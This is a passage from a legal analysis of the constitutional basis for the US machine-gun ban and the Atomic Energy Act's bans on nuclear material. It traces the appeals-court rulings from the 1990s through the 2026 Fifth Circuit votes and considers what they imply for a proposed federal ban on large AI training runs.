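Congress gave almost no explanation for the machine-gun ban, whereas the Controlled Substances Act came with findings on why Congress had to control local production. The ban is one short subsection, section 922(o) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added at the last minute to a 1986 law that mostly loosened gun rules. It looks much like the school-zone law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Lopez*. The federal appeals courts have upheld it anyway, except in one 2003 ruling that the same court later reversed. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Commerce Clause allows it. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fell one vote short of hearing a direct challenge with all its judges.

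### How a ban on possession stops production

The ban makes it unlawful "for any person to transfer or possess a machinegun", with two exceptions (Sloviter 1996, *United States v. Rybar*). Federal, state and local government bodies, and people acting under their authority, may have machine guns. People may also keep or lawfully sell a machine gun that was lawfully possessed before the ban took effect on May 19, 1986. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

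The ban does not mention manufacture, but nobody can build a machine gun without possessing it. Even an unfinished gun may count, because Congress used the definition in the National Firearms Act of 1934, which includes the frame of a machine gun and any part designed solely to turn an ordinary gun into one. The 1934 Act also requires people to register a machine gun and get federal approval before making it. *United States v. Kenney* (Flaum, 1996) explains that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) stopped approving private applications after 1986, because anyone it approved would break the new law by having the gun. Factories still build machine guns for the army and the police, but the ban freezes the legal supply in private hands at its 1986 level. According to a January 2026 ruling reprinted in *Wilson v. United States* (Hawkins and Itoh), the ATF's register lists about 235,000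 machine guns that private citizens may still trade, though some may no longer work.

Banning possession helps prosecutors because they do not have to prove who made the gun. Congress could likewise write a training ban to forbid possession of any model above the threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban both possession and development.

The ban also lacks what *Lopez* called a jurisdictional element, because prosecutors don't have to show that the gun, or any part of it, ever crossed a state line. Congress made no findings about machine guns kept within one state. Flaum recounted that the only explanation on record came from the amendment's sponsor, Representative William Hughes of New Jersey, who said, "I do not know why anyone would object to the banning of machine guns."

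### Six courts and their reasons

After *Lopez*, people charged under section 922(o) argued that it was unconstitutional too, because both laws punished gun possession without requiring proof of a link to commerce. The appeals courts answered that the school-zone law covered every kind of gun but only in certain places, to protect schools, while the machine-gun ban covers one product everywhere. Flaum described the ban as an attempt to regulate "the whole of an economic activity, the trade in machine guns." The courts also pointed out that Congress had regulated machine guns since 1934, whereas the justices in *Lopez* had seen the school-zone law as a sharp break with earlier gun laws.

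The courts disagreed, however, about which of the three categories of commerce power the ban belonged to. The Ninth Circuit, in *United States v. Rambo* (1996), put it under the channels of interstate commerce. It reasoned that because guns already lawfully owned in 1986 are exempt, nobody can unlawfully possess a machine gun unless someone has first unlawfully transferred it, so punishing possession is a way to control sales. In *United States v. Beuckelaere* (Contie 1996), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, adopted this reasoning and added that the market for machine guns is national. The reasoning fit the facts of that case reasonably well, because Gary Beuckelaere, a Michigan collector, had bought his pistols and conversion parts from a dealer in Kentucky, along with instructions for using them.

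The weakness of this argument is that people can make machine guns at home. John Kenney, the defendant in Flaum's case, had a semi-automatic pistol that someone had converted to fire continuously. The owner of a semi-automatic pistol can do this himself, without any unlawful sale. Flaum noted that ordinary wear might even turn a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one. An unlawful sale may also take place entirely inside one state. The argument would be weaker still for a training ban, since a company can train a model and keep it without any transfer taking place.

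The Tenth Circuit had reasoned differently in *United States v. Wilks* (1995), holding that machine guns are things in interstate commerce, commodities that businesses sell across state lines for profit. Contie also relied on this reasoning. Flaum thought it was correct but incomplete, because it did not explain how Congress could regulate a gun that stayed in one state. Judge Richard Suhrheinrich, dissenting from Contie's opinion, compared the majority's switching between the categories to a thaumatrope, a spinning toy that makes the pictures on its two sides look like one.

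The remaining category was activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, under which the Court had tested the school-zone law. Flaum used it for the Seventh Circuit. Because Congress had given no explanation, he wrote, the link to commerce had to be apparent and not "creatively inferred". He refused to rely on an earlier Ninth Circuit argument about the insurance costs of violent crime, which the Supreme Court had rejected in *Lopez*. He relied instead on the case about Filburn's wheat. Congress wanted to hold the number of privately owned machine guns at its 1986 level, and people who build their own defeat that aim even if they never sell them, so he considered the ban an essential part of a larger regulation of the gun trade.

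This reasoning is nearly circular. Any ban on possession will partly fail if some people may still own the item, so a ban's aim cannot by itself show that it regulates a market. Flaum's argument is more convincing if the larger regulation is the older system of taxes, licences and registration, which Congress had been building for fifty years before it stopped the supply.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, relied on the same category later in 1996. Raymond Rybar, a licensed gun dealer, had sold two submachine guns at a Pennsylvania gun show for $600 in all. Judge Sloviter reasoned that banning possession reduces demand, because people have less reason to buy what they may not keep. She added that most people who possess an illegal machine gun must have got it through an illegal sale, so Congress could reasonably treat possession as part of an economic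 activity. This is a more modest form of the channels argument, which had to be true only of most owners because a court judging substantial effects adds up everyone's conduct.

The Fifth Circuit was more divided. A three-judge panel upheld the ban two to one in *United States v. Kirk* (1995), but the court then agreed to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges, which vacated the panel's decision. In 1997 the full court split evenly. The tie left the trial court's judgment against Kirk in place but set no precedent. Judge Patrick Higginbotham, who would have upheld the ban, had collected evidence that machine guns hinder federal drug enforcement. Judge Edith Jones called the ban "a clone" of the school-zone law.

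The issue came back within months in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Knutson* (1997), this time before a panel of three that included Higginbotham. The panel upheld the ban in a short unsigned opinion. The judges thought most illegal possession was the last step in an interstate sale. Rather than argue about the rare home-made gun, they took what they called "the path of least resistance" and asked only whether possession had a substantial effect on interstate commerce. They wrote that the effect of machine guns on commerce was obvious "to the naked eye", but they rested the decision on findings Congress had made when it passed earlier gun laws. Congress had not repeated those findings in 1986, but the judges held that they "subsist in the cumulative memory of Congress." *Knutson* has bound every later Fifth Circuit panel on a question that had just split the full court evenly.

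So the courts agreed on the result much more than on the reason for it. The rulings that rest on past regulation would do little to help defend a training ban. Flaum called the 1986 ban "not novel but incremental", and the *Knutson* panel quoted him. Congress has never taxed or licensed AI training runs, and a law that started by banning them would be as new as the school-zone law was in 1990. Defenders could still rely on the argument about controlling a market.

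### Alito's dissent and the majority's reply

The best-known attack on the ban is Samuel Alito's dissent in *Rybar*, written when he was a judge on the Third Circuit. He began by asking whether *Lopez* had been "a constitutional freak". He thought that if it had not, the ban could not stand in its present form, because it was the existing law most similar to the one struck down in *Lopez*. He did not object to controlling machine guns, and he noted that every state in the circuit already restricted them.

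Alito first rejected the argument that Congress may ban possession of machine guns because possession affects the interstate market for them. Practically everything has some sort of interstate market, he reasoned, so the same argument would let Congress ban possession of almost anything. He read *Lopez* as blocking this. Merely having a gun, unlike growing wheat as Filburn did, is not economic activity. Alito could not see why a machine gun on its owner's land was any more commercial than a gun in a school zone.

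He was more sympathetic to the argument that machine guns kept within one state help racketeers and drug traffickers enough to affect interstate commerce. He wrote that he took it "very seriously" but that nobody had offered appreciable proof. Congress's 1968 findings dealt with guns moving between states, and no law passed with those findings had covered purely local possession without proof of a link to commerce. The House report that the majority cited accompanied a bill without a machine-gun ban. The same committee had considered another bill that contained one and had not recommended it.

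Alito might have voted differently if Congress had added a jurisdictional element or made findings about local possession, or if the government had produced evidence that such possession affects interstate commerce.

Sloviter replied that no authority allowed judges to make such a demand. *Lopez* had not made findings compulsory, she wrote, and courts owe deference to the other branches. Nothing in that case required Congress or the executive "to play Show and Tell with the federal courts". She also thought a nationwide ban was more likely to affect commerce than one covering only the land around schools. Alito called the first point "simply wrong". He said the government was a litigant like any other, and there was nothing odd about asking it to support its case. On the second point, he accepted that a wider ban might well have a larger effect, but said this did not make owning a gun any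 more commercial.

Alito was right that neither Congress nor the Justice Department had tried to measure how home-kept machine guns affect interstate commerce. But the Supreme Court later took a view much closer to Sloviter's on how much proof a court may ask for. In *Raich* it required neither specific findings nor figures. Alito joined the Court in January 2006, too late to take part in that case. In 2016 he wrote the majority opinion in *Taylor*, the marijuana-robbery case, and treated *Raich* as settled.

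His dissent would also threaten a training ban less than it threatened the machine-gun ban. A careful drafter would include findings about training runs inside one state and probably a jurisdictional element too, and Alito wrote that either might have been enough to save the machine-gun ban. More important, he objected to a ban on possession, which he contrasted with the production of wheat, and training a model is a kind of production. If a court followed Alito, a ban on training would be more likely to survive than a ban on possessing the trained model. Congress made the opposite choice in 1986, when it banned possession rather than production.

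### Navegar and a ban on manufacture itself

In 1994, Congress explicitly banned the manufacture of certain guns. The law made it a crime to "manufacture, transfer, or possess" what it called semiautomatic assault weapons, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger. It listed some by name and defined others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Like the 1986 ban, it exempted guns that people already lawfully owned. It expired in 2004.

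Two gun manufacturers sued without waiting to be indicted. Navegar, a Florida company that traded as Intratec, made the TEC-9, the model of pistol in Kenney's case. Penn Arms made a shotgun with a revolving magazine. In 1997 the appeals court in Washington let them challenge the parts of the law that named their products, because the threat of prosecution was plain, but not the parts that defined guns by their features. An AI company that wanted to contest a training ban would also prefer to sue before risking a prison sentence. It would have a better chance of getting into court early if the law clearly covered a training run it was planning.

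The companies lost in *Navegar v. United States* (1999). They argued, as Rybar had, that the law contained no jurisdictional element and no findings. The judges treated the law as a regulation of activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. They readily upheld the bans on manufacture and transfer, since a company that makes guns for a national market is taking part in that market. They upheld the ban on possession as a way of reducing demand, and concluded from the record of congressional hearings that Congress had wanted to stop the guns moving between states. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

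Of the gun cases, *Navegar* is the closest to a dispute between the government and a large AI developer, because it involved a commercial manufacturer, a named product and a direct ban on making it. But the companies challenged the law on its face, and the government could defeat that challenge by pointing to businesses like theirs. The court did not have to decide whether Congress could punish a hobbyist who built one of these guns at home and kept it.

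### Robert Stewart's home-made guns

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Arizona and seven other western states, faced that question in the case of Robert Stewart, an Arizona man who sold kits of parts for building .50-calibre rifles and advertised them on the internet. Federal agents found that he had an earlier conviction for a machine-gun offence, and an undercover agent bought some of the kits. When agents searched Stewart's home, they found 31 guns, including five machine guns that he had machined and assembled himself. A jury convicted him of possessing the machine guns and of possessing guns as a felon.

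In 2003 the Ninth Circuit reversed Stewart's machine-gun convictions and upheld the other. Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion held section 922(o) unconstitutional as applied to Stewart. The circuit's own precedent, *Rambo*, rested on the premise that every illegal machine gun has passed through an illegal transfer, but Stewart's guns had not. The government argued that some of the parts had come from other states. Kozinski answered that nearly everything people own contains something that once travelled in commerce. Stewart had done much more than assemble a kit, and the finished guns were new objects that had never been on any market.

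Kozinski also thought that *Wickard* did not cover the case. Filburn grew wheat that he would otherwise have had to buy, whereas a man who builds a machine gun may be doing it as a hobby or adding to a collection. Without evidence that he means to sell the gun, Kozinski reasoned, its connection to interstate commerce is remote. Because he considered the guns outside the market, he concluded under *Lopez* and *Morrison* that possessing them was not economic. The law also had no jurisdictional element and no findings to make up for that.

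A company charged under a training ban would want to use nearly all of this reasoning. Its chips may have come from Taiwan and its data from many places, but the weights did not exist until the training run produced them, and the company may never have offered the model to anyone.

The government asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. In June 2005, just after deciding *Raich*, the Court set aside the judgment and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of that decision. Such an order means that a new decision may change the outcome, but it does not decide which side is right.

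In 2006 Kozinski wrote for the court again, and this time it upheld the convictions. Like home-grown marijuana, a home-made machine gun can enter the illegal market. Federal law regulates guns in detail, as it does drugs, and the possession ban is part of that scheme. Because the court applied aggregation and the rational basis test, the government did not need to prove that Stewart's five guns had any effect on commerce, or that he planned to sell them.

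The second *Stewart* ruling goes further than *Raich*. Stevens had stressed that nobody can tell one batch of marijuana from another. Stewart made his guns himself, and an expert could easily have told them from factory models. Kozinski held that even a gun of unique design can enter the market and affect supply and demand. That matters for AI because two companies' models are not interchangeable like two bags of marijuana, though they may compete for the same customers. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also bind the federal courts in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

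In 2013 the Ninth Circuit applied *Stewart* to guns manufactured for sale. Montana had passed a law declaring that guns made and kept in the state were beyond Congress's power over commerce. Gary Marbut, a gun-rights campaigner, wanted to use that law to make a small rifle called the Montana Buckaroo and sell it to Montanans without the federal licence that gun manufacturers need. The court ruled against him because some of his rifles could end up in other states, whatever he intended, and that gave Congress a rational basis for regulating all of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

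### The Fifth Circuit reopens the question

For about twenty years after *Raich* the matter seemed settled, but a killing in Texas reopened it. In May 2023 Jamaion Wilson bought a gun for $300 outside a petrol station, found that it was fake, and shot the seller dead with a pistol fitted with a "Glock switch", a small device that makes a pistol fire continuously. He pleaded guilty to possessing a machine gun, received the maximum sentence of ten years, and appealed, arguing that the ban violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. On January 12, 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges rejected that argument because an earlier panel had already done so.

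Judge Don Willett, who wrote the panel's opinion, also wrote a separate opinion on an issue Wilson had not raised. In that opinion, which Hawkins and Itoh also reprinted, he doubted that Congress had the power to pass the ban. He wrote that possessing a gun "fits uneasily" into any of the three categories, and that considering everyone's possession together does not help because possession is not economic activity.

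Willett directed most of his criticism at *Knutson*. That panel had relied on two kinds of earlier law, a tax on machine guns and licensing for gun dealers. Courts do not ask why Congress imposed a tax, so Congress can tax nearly anything. It can also regulate businesses engaged in interstate commerce, even when the rules reach some local activity. If a tax and a licence then count as history that justifies a prohibition, Congress can prohibit anything as long as it goes "step by step". Willett compared this to boiling a frog. He pointed out that 34 states have their own machine-gun bans, so striking down the federal law would not make the guns legal everywhere.

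His point about *Knutson* is good, but it does not defeat the case for the ban. *Knutson* is older than *Raich*, and a government lawyer defending section 922(o) today would start with *Raich* and *Stewart*. Willett's separate opinion cites *Raich* for the list of three categories but does not explain why federal power should reach home-grown marijuana but not a home-made machine gun. He could say that growing is economic and possessing is not, but the Court upheld a ban on possessing marijuana too.

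On April 30 the full Fifth Circuit voted ten to seven to deny Wilson's request for a rehearing (*United States v. Wilson*, 2026). Willett, who voted with the majority, called *Knutson* "dubious" in the order and said he would welcome a suitable case on the Commerce Clause, the Second Amendment or both. He thought Wilson's case was unsuitable because Wilson had never argued that Congress lacked the power, and the court could not make that argument for him. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod and Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan joined Willett.

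Judge James Ho dissented. Most of his opinion concerns the Second Amendment, but he added that the ban raised the same worries about federal power that he had voiced in 2022, in the case of a felon convicted of having ammunition. He wrote that nine of the seventeen judges seemed to see difficulties in the court's precedents, counting the seven who wanted a rehearing plus Willett and Elrod. The precedent in dispute was about the right to bear arms, so his count does not show that nine judges doubt the ban under the Commerce Clause.

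A case that did raise the Commerce Clause was already under way. The Temple Gun Club, in Texas, and three gun owners had sued the federal government to be allowed to modify their guns in ways the ban forbids. They say they would do all the work inside one state. On appeal, they asked the full Fifth Circuit to take the case at once, skipping the usual three-judge panel, which would have had to follow *Knutson*. On November 4 the court refused by nine votes to eight (*Temple Gun Club v. Blanche*, 2026).

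The closeness of that vote is weak evidence of how the judges view the ban. A judge may want the full court to take a case in order to uphold a law, or may think a law invalid and still prefer to let a panel go first, and the nine gave no reasons. Seven judges had changed sides since April. Willett and Elrod now voted to hear the case, as their earlier opinion had suggested they might, and so did Judges Stephen Higginson and Dana Douglas. Jones, who in 1997 had called the ban a clone of the school-zone law, voted against, along with two others who had wanted to rehear Wilson's case.

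Judge Andrew Oldham, joined by Ho, explained why he would have taken the case. The full court had already agreed to reconsider the Commerce Clause in *United States v. Squire*, which concerns section 922(g), the federal ban on gun possession by felons. That ban has a jurisdictional element, while the machine-gun ban, section 922(o), does not. He reasoned that if the element matters, the machine-gun ban is the weaker of the two. He also thought it strange to settle the limits of federal criminal law in a repeat offender's case when law-abiding gun owners were raising the same question.

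Curtis Squire's case may now decide more than the gun club's. According to Reason's *How a street brawl led to a 5th Circuit case* (2026), New Orleans police arrested him after a street fight in which someone fired dozens of shots. Tests showed that the pistol in his home was not the one fired in the fight, and local prosecutors dropped the charge. He still got more than four years in federal prison for having the pistol, because of an earlier conviction for selling heroin. He argues that Congress cannot punish local, noncommercial possession. When the court agreed in July to rehear the case, Higginson warned that a ruling for Squire on that point would undermine "much of the United States Code."

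If the full court sides with Squire, *Knutson* could hardly survive, since the machine-gun ban doesn't even require prosecutors to prove a link to commerce, as the felon ban does. If the judges uphold the felon ban only because of that requirement, the machine-gun ban will remain open to challenge, and the gun club can ask again after a panel rules. A decision that possession itself substantially affects commerce would strengthen both laws. Only a broad ruling for Squire would much threaten a training ban, because the case concerns possession and a training ban would mainly restrict making something.

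The Commerce Clause question has not yet reached the Supreme Court. Wilson has asked the justices to hear his case, but the petition by his lawyer, Itoh (2026), in *Wilson v. United States*, raises only the Second Amendment. It asks the Court to hold the case until it decides *Viramontes* and *Grant*, two challenges to bans on AR-15 rifles that the Court has agreed to hear, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 10/5/2026* (2026). A victory for Wilson would therefore not change Congress's commerce power. But if the Fifth Circuit struck down section 922(o) for lack of federal power, its decision would contradict every other appeals court that has ruled on the ban, and the Supreme Court usually agrees to hear a case when a lower court has held a federal criminal law unconstitutional.

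## Control of nuclear material as a matter of national defence: the Atomic Energy Act

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Nobody was trading in plutonium then, whereas people were already buying and selling marijuana and machine guns when Congress banned them. Almost all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country came from the government's own wartime plants. Even so, Congress forbade private citizens to produce either material, mainly for reasons of national defence. The Act is therefore the nearest precedent for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody sells yet. But hardly anyone has disputed Congress's power to pass the Act, so courts have written very little about where that power comes from.

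These materials matter because they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which cannot do this, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb, and it can make uranium-233 from thorium. Under the current statute, plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235 are all "special nuclear material".

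### From government ownership to private licences

One purpose of the first law, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), was government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all such material in the country, including any produced later. Existing owners would receive compensation. The Commission also had to own nearly all the plants that produced the material, though it hired companies such as General Electric to run them.

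As the one exception to this monopoly, a private laboratory could own production equipment useful for research if the Commission judged that the equipment could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress therefore based the first nuclear threshold on capability and left the Commission to judge it. Congress admitted in the Act that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined". It declared defence the paramount objective and did not mention interstate commerce in its opening statement of reasons.

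By 1954 President Eisenhower wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let them own reactors under a federal licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel. A section since removed from the U.S. Code made all special nuclear material in the country government property. Power companies leased their uranium from the Commission, which paid them a fair price for the plutonium that formed in their reactors. This gave Congress another reason to regulate, because it found that when the government lets others use its property, it must regulate that use to protect national defence and public safety.

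Ten years later, the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act let companies own the material too. Congress gave up the title it had claimed and repealed two of its findings, one about government property and another that called federal ownership essential to defence. A clause reprinted in the notes to section 2012 of the U.S. Code preserved the Commission's existing authority to regulate, so a company could own plutonium but still needed a licence to possess it. Since 1964, the government has been able to defend the ban as a rule about its own property only where it owns the material.

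### What the Act forbids today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian licensing in 1975. Under section 2131 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, nobody in the United States may manufacture, possess or use a production facility or a utilization facility without a licence. A production facility is one that can make special nuclear material in amounts that matter for defence, or in a way that affects public safety. Utilization facilities include ordinary power reactors.

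Section 2077 of the U.S. Code bars anyone from acquiring, owning, possessing or transferring nuclear material without a licence. The section mentions production only outside the United States. It does not need to mention domestic production, because someone who secretly makes plutonium already breaks the law by having the reactor and then by having the plutonium. Since 1990, regulators have licensed enrichment plants mainly under the rules for materials, and the ban on possession is the main restriction on these plants. Congress also used a ban on possession to control machine guns.

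The Commission may not issue a licence for special nuclear material if it finds that doing so would harm the common defence or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. It may exempt small quantities, or particular uses and users, but only if it finds that the exemption would do neither. The default is therefore prohibition, and the charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill would work similarly once the new department was running.

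A separate section for weapons, section 2122 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to knowingly manufacture or possess an atomic weapon, or to participate in developing one. (The Act also restricts information about weapon design, which led to a free-speech dispute with the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.) In 2004 Congress added a jurisdictional element to this section, so prosecutors must now show that the offence affected interstate or foreign commerce or had another listed federal connection, such as an American offender acting abroad. Congress did not add one to the bans on facilities and materials. Those bans apply even to a reactor that never leaves its owner's land, so they raise the same constitutional question as the machine-gun ban.

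Violating either of those two bans ordinarily carries a maximum sentence of ten years under section 2272 of the U.S. Code, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Until 1969, offenders with that intent could face the death penalty. The weapons offence carries at least 25 years, or at least 30 if the offender uses or threatens to use the weapon. The Sanders–Casar bill has a 20-year maximum, which its sponsors likened to these penalties. That is lower than the minimum for the weapons offence and twice the ordinary maximum for having plutonium without a licence.

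### A threshold measured in grams

Most proposed training bans depend on a number, and nuclear regulators have used numbers for decades. The most important is the formula quantity, defined in section 73.2 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*. As of July 2026 the calculation was

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium),

and a total of 5,000 or more put a site in the highest security class, Category I. The uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. Plutonium and uranium-233 count for more because a bomb needs less of them.

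Suppose a fuel laboratory has 500 grams of plutonium and 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 3,600 grams of uranium-235. Its total is 3,600 + 2.5 × 500, or 4,850, just short of Category I. Another 100 grams of plutonium would raise the total to 5,100 and put the laboratory in Category I. A warehouse holding ten tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4.5 per cent, has 450,000 grams of uranium-235, but its total is zero. It belongs to the lowest of the three categories because a thief would have to enrich the fuel much further to make a bomb.

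A site above the line needs a trained armed response team and must meet stricter rules for keeping track of its material. But a laboratory needs a licence whether it has 4,850 grams on this scale or 5,100. Under most of the AI proposals, by contrast, work above the threshold would be a crime or at least need permission, so developers would have much more reason to stay just under it. To prevent companies from staying under the nuclear line by dividing their material between sites, the Commission can count it as a single total if the sites are close enough together. A training ban would need a similar rule for a developer that splits one run between several data centres.

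The classes have needed revision as technology changed. The rules for protecting material in the middle class, Category II, date from 1979. When regulators tightened security after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the only licensed sites in that class were reactors that did not generate power, such as those at universities. Many of the small reactors now under development would use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, and larger stocks from the upper part of that range fall into Category II.

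In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed new rules for the class that would specify what a site's security must achieve and leave more of the methods to the company. The summary of the proposed changes to definitions does not mention the formula quantity. The proposal would also reduce the number of security exercises at Category I sites from four a year to at most three. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, harshly criticized most of the plan in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), but made an exception for the part on this newer fuel, which it thought regulators had previously treated as less dangerous than it is. As of September, the final rule was due on January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order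 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The Commission can make these changes itself because Congress let it define the classes by regulation. If Congress wrote a threshold of 10^25 operations into a criminal statute without letting an agency adjust it, Congress would have to pass another law each time the threshold went out of date.

Many states license smaller amounts of nuclear material under agreements with the Commission. A second proposed rule would drop the federal security requirements for those states' licensees that hold material of low strategic significance and leave oversight of that material to the states, according to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026). The proposal fits poorly with the idea that every gram is a matter of national defence, though Congress would keep the power to return oversight to the federal government.

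### The findings, and courts that took them for granted

Since 1954 the Act has relied on several federal powers. In section 2012, Congress found that atomic energy is vital to the common defence and security, that the processing and use of nuclear materials affect interstate and foreign commerce, and that regulation is necessary to protect public health and safety. The first two reasons matter more to a court because protecting health and safety is normally the states' job.

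Congress also made the unusual finding that the need to guard against "possible interstate damage" from nuclear facilities puts their operation in interstate commerce. This reasoning depends on the harm an accident could do and does not require a market. Supporters of a training ban, whose main argument is also about catastrophe, would want to copy it. They could cite *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may regulate activities causing pollution or other environmental hazards in more than one state. A critic would answer that *Hodel* concerned coal mining, a commercial activity, and that in *Lopez* the Court rejected an argument based on the national costs of violence. Radiation drifting over a state line is a more direct effect than a frightened pupil's lost productivity. An AI system that broke into computers in other states would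 have a similarly direct effect, but a prediction that a future model might do so is less direct.

No published decision appears to settle whether Congress had the power to ban private production or possession of special nuclear material. Many cases concern the Act, but the people who brought them raised other issues.

In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), an opponent of two planned reactors near Miami argued that the Commission should have required the power company to protect the reactors against an attack from Cuba. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commission could leave defence against enemy attacks to the military. It interpreted the Act's phrase "common defense and security" as referring to matters such as keeping nuclear material out of the wrong hands and ensuring that the armed forces had enough. It also called the Act "virtually unique" in how much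 it left to the agency. A government lawyer could cite *Siegel* to show that Congress can give a regulator wide discretion over a dangerous technology, but the court did not consider whether Congress could regulate the technology at all.

*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) was a constitutional challenge to a different law, which limited the total damages the nuclear industry would pay after an accident to $560 million. People living near planned reactors in the Carolinas argued that the limit deprived them of property without due process. The Supreme Court upheld it as "a classic example of an economic regulation", which needed only a rational justification. That description is useful to anyone defending nuclear licensing under the Commerce Clause, though the Court applied it to the limit on damages rather than to licensing.

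Other disputes were about how much the Act leaves to the states. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Court let California halt new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. California's reason was economic, but the Court held that a state could not have acted out of concern about radiation safety, which Congress had reserved almost entirely for the federal government. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court voted six to three to let Virginia ban uranium mining, because the Act does not regulate mining on private land. Federal law overrides state law only if Congress had the power to pass it, so in both cases the Court assumed that the Act was valid, and nobody had asked it to examine that assumption.

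The most recent case is *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowner objected to a licence for a private company to store used reactor fuel in west Texas, arguing that the Act did not let the Commission license such a site. The Court ruled against them, six to three, because they had not properly become parties to the Commission's licensing proceeding and so could not challenge its decision in court. It did not decide whether the Act authorised the licence. A win for Texas would have narrowed the Commission's powers under the Act, but not Congress's powers under the Constitution.

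The closest thing to a ruling on federal power is a passage in *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about low-level radioactive waste from places such as hospitals and power plants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that Congress could regulate the waste's disposal because companies buy and sell space in disposal sites across state lines. New York did not dispute this. It objected that Congress had tried to make states take ownership of the waste, and the Court agreed that Congress could not force them to. The same limit would apply to a training ban if Congress ordered state officials to enforce it.

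These cases give only limited support to a training ban. The Supreme Court has said that questions which "merely lurk in the record" of a case, without argument or a ruling, do not become precedents. The long lack of challenges to the Act also has an ordinary explanation. Companies with nuclear licences have benefited from federal fuel and the cap on damages and would risk both by attacking the Act, and hardly anyone else can make plutonium.

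If somebody challenged the Act now, the government would probably win under *Raich*. A civilian nuclear industry has grown up since 1946, and its companies buy and sell fuel across the country under detailed federal rules. Home-made plutonium could be stolen or sold into illegal trade as easily as home-grown marijuana. But that argument depends on the broad view of the commerce power that Justice Clarence Thomas and others want the Court to abandon. If the Court did so, the government would need another basis for the Act.

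### Defence, property and treaties

The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, and pass laws that are necessary and proper for doing so. The 1946 Act fitted these powers well. The government was building nuclear weapons, needed all the material it could get, and wanted to keep it from the rest of the world. Reserving a scarce military material for the armed forces is an obvious way to support them.

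Congress has also used its war powers to stop people making an ordinary product. In November 1918, days after the armistice, it passed the War-Time Prohibition Act, which banned the sale of spirits and the production of beer and wine until the army had demobilised. The Supreme Court upheld the law's application to distillers in 1919. In January 1920, in *Ruppert v. Caffey*, it upheld a stricter version that stopped a New York brewer from making beer too weak to intoxicate. Congress passed both laws before national prohibition took effect under the Eighteenth Amendment. Opponents of a training ban who argue that it took an amendment to ban alcohol production would have to explain these cases. They could say that the country was still legally at war, the ban was temporary, and four of the nine justices dissented in *Ruppert*.

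In 1948 the Court relied on the war powers again, in *Woods v. Miller*, to uphold rent controls during the housing shortage that followed the Second World War. Justice William O. Douglas warned that a war power covering every lasting effect of war could override all the other limits on Congress. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but complained that the war power was "vague, undefined and undefinable". In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), the Court allowed Congress to let veterans sue state employers that would not take them back after military service. The five-justice majority described the power to build and maintain the armed forces as broad, and did not require the country to be at war. But a law that protects soldiers' jobs directly helps the army recruit, and it would take more explanation to show how a ban on private AI research serves the armed forces.

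The second possible basis is Congress's power to make rules for federal property. This basis was strong between 1954 and 1964, because reactor owners were using the government's fuel. It was weaker as an explanation of how the government could claim ownership of material that somebody else had produced, which required another power, presumably defence. For AI, the property power would let Congress forbid large training runs on government computers or in data centres on federal land. To forbid them elsewhere, the government would first have to buy or seize the chips or the models, and owners would demand compensation.

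Treaties offer only limited support for the nuclear ban. The main agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons but recognises the United States as a country that has them. It doesn't require the United States to stop its citizens from making plutonium for civilian use. Later treaties do require members to punish the theft of nuclear material and the possession of radioactive material for terrorism, but the Act is older and much broader than those duties. One purpose stated in section 2013 of the Act is to ensure that the government can make and enforce agreements on nuclear material with other countries. Campaigners could make the same case for a training ban, since an American president could hardly promise to limit training while American companies were free to ignore the limit. In *Missouri v. Holland*, however, Congress was carrying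 out an existing treaty.

### *Bond* and the limits of a treaty-based ban

Courts may interpret a law narrowly even when it carries out a treaty. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months, she put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed the chemicals, and her only injury was a burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received six years in prison.

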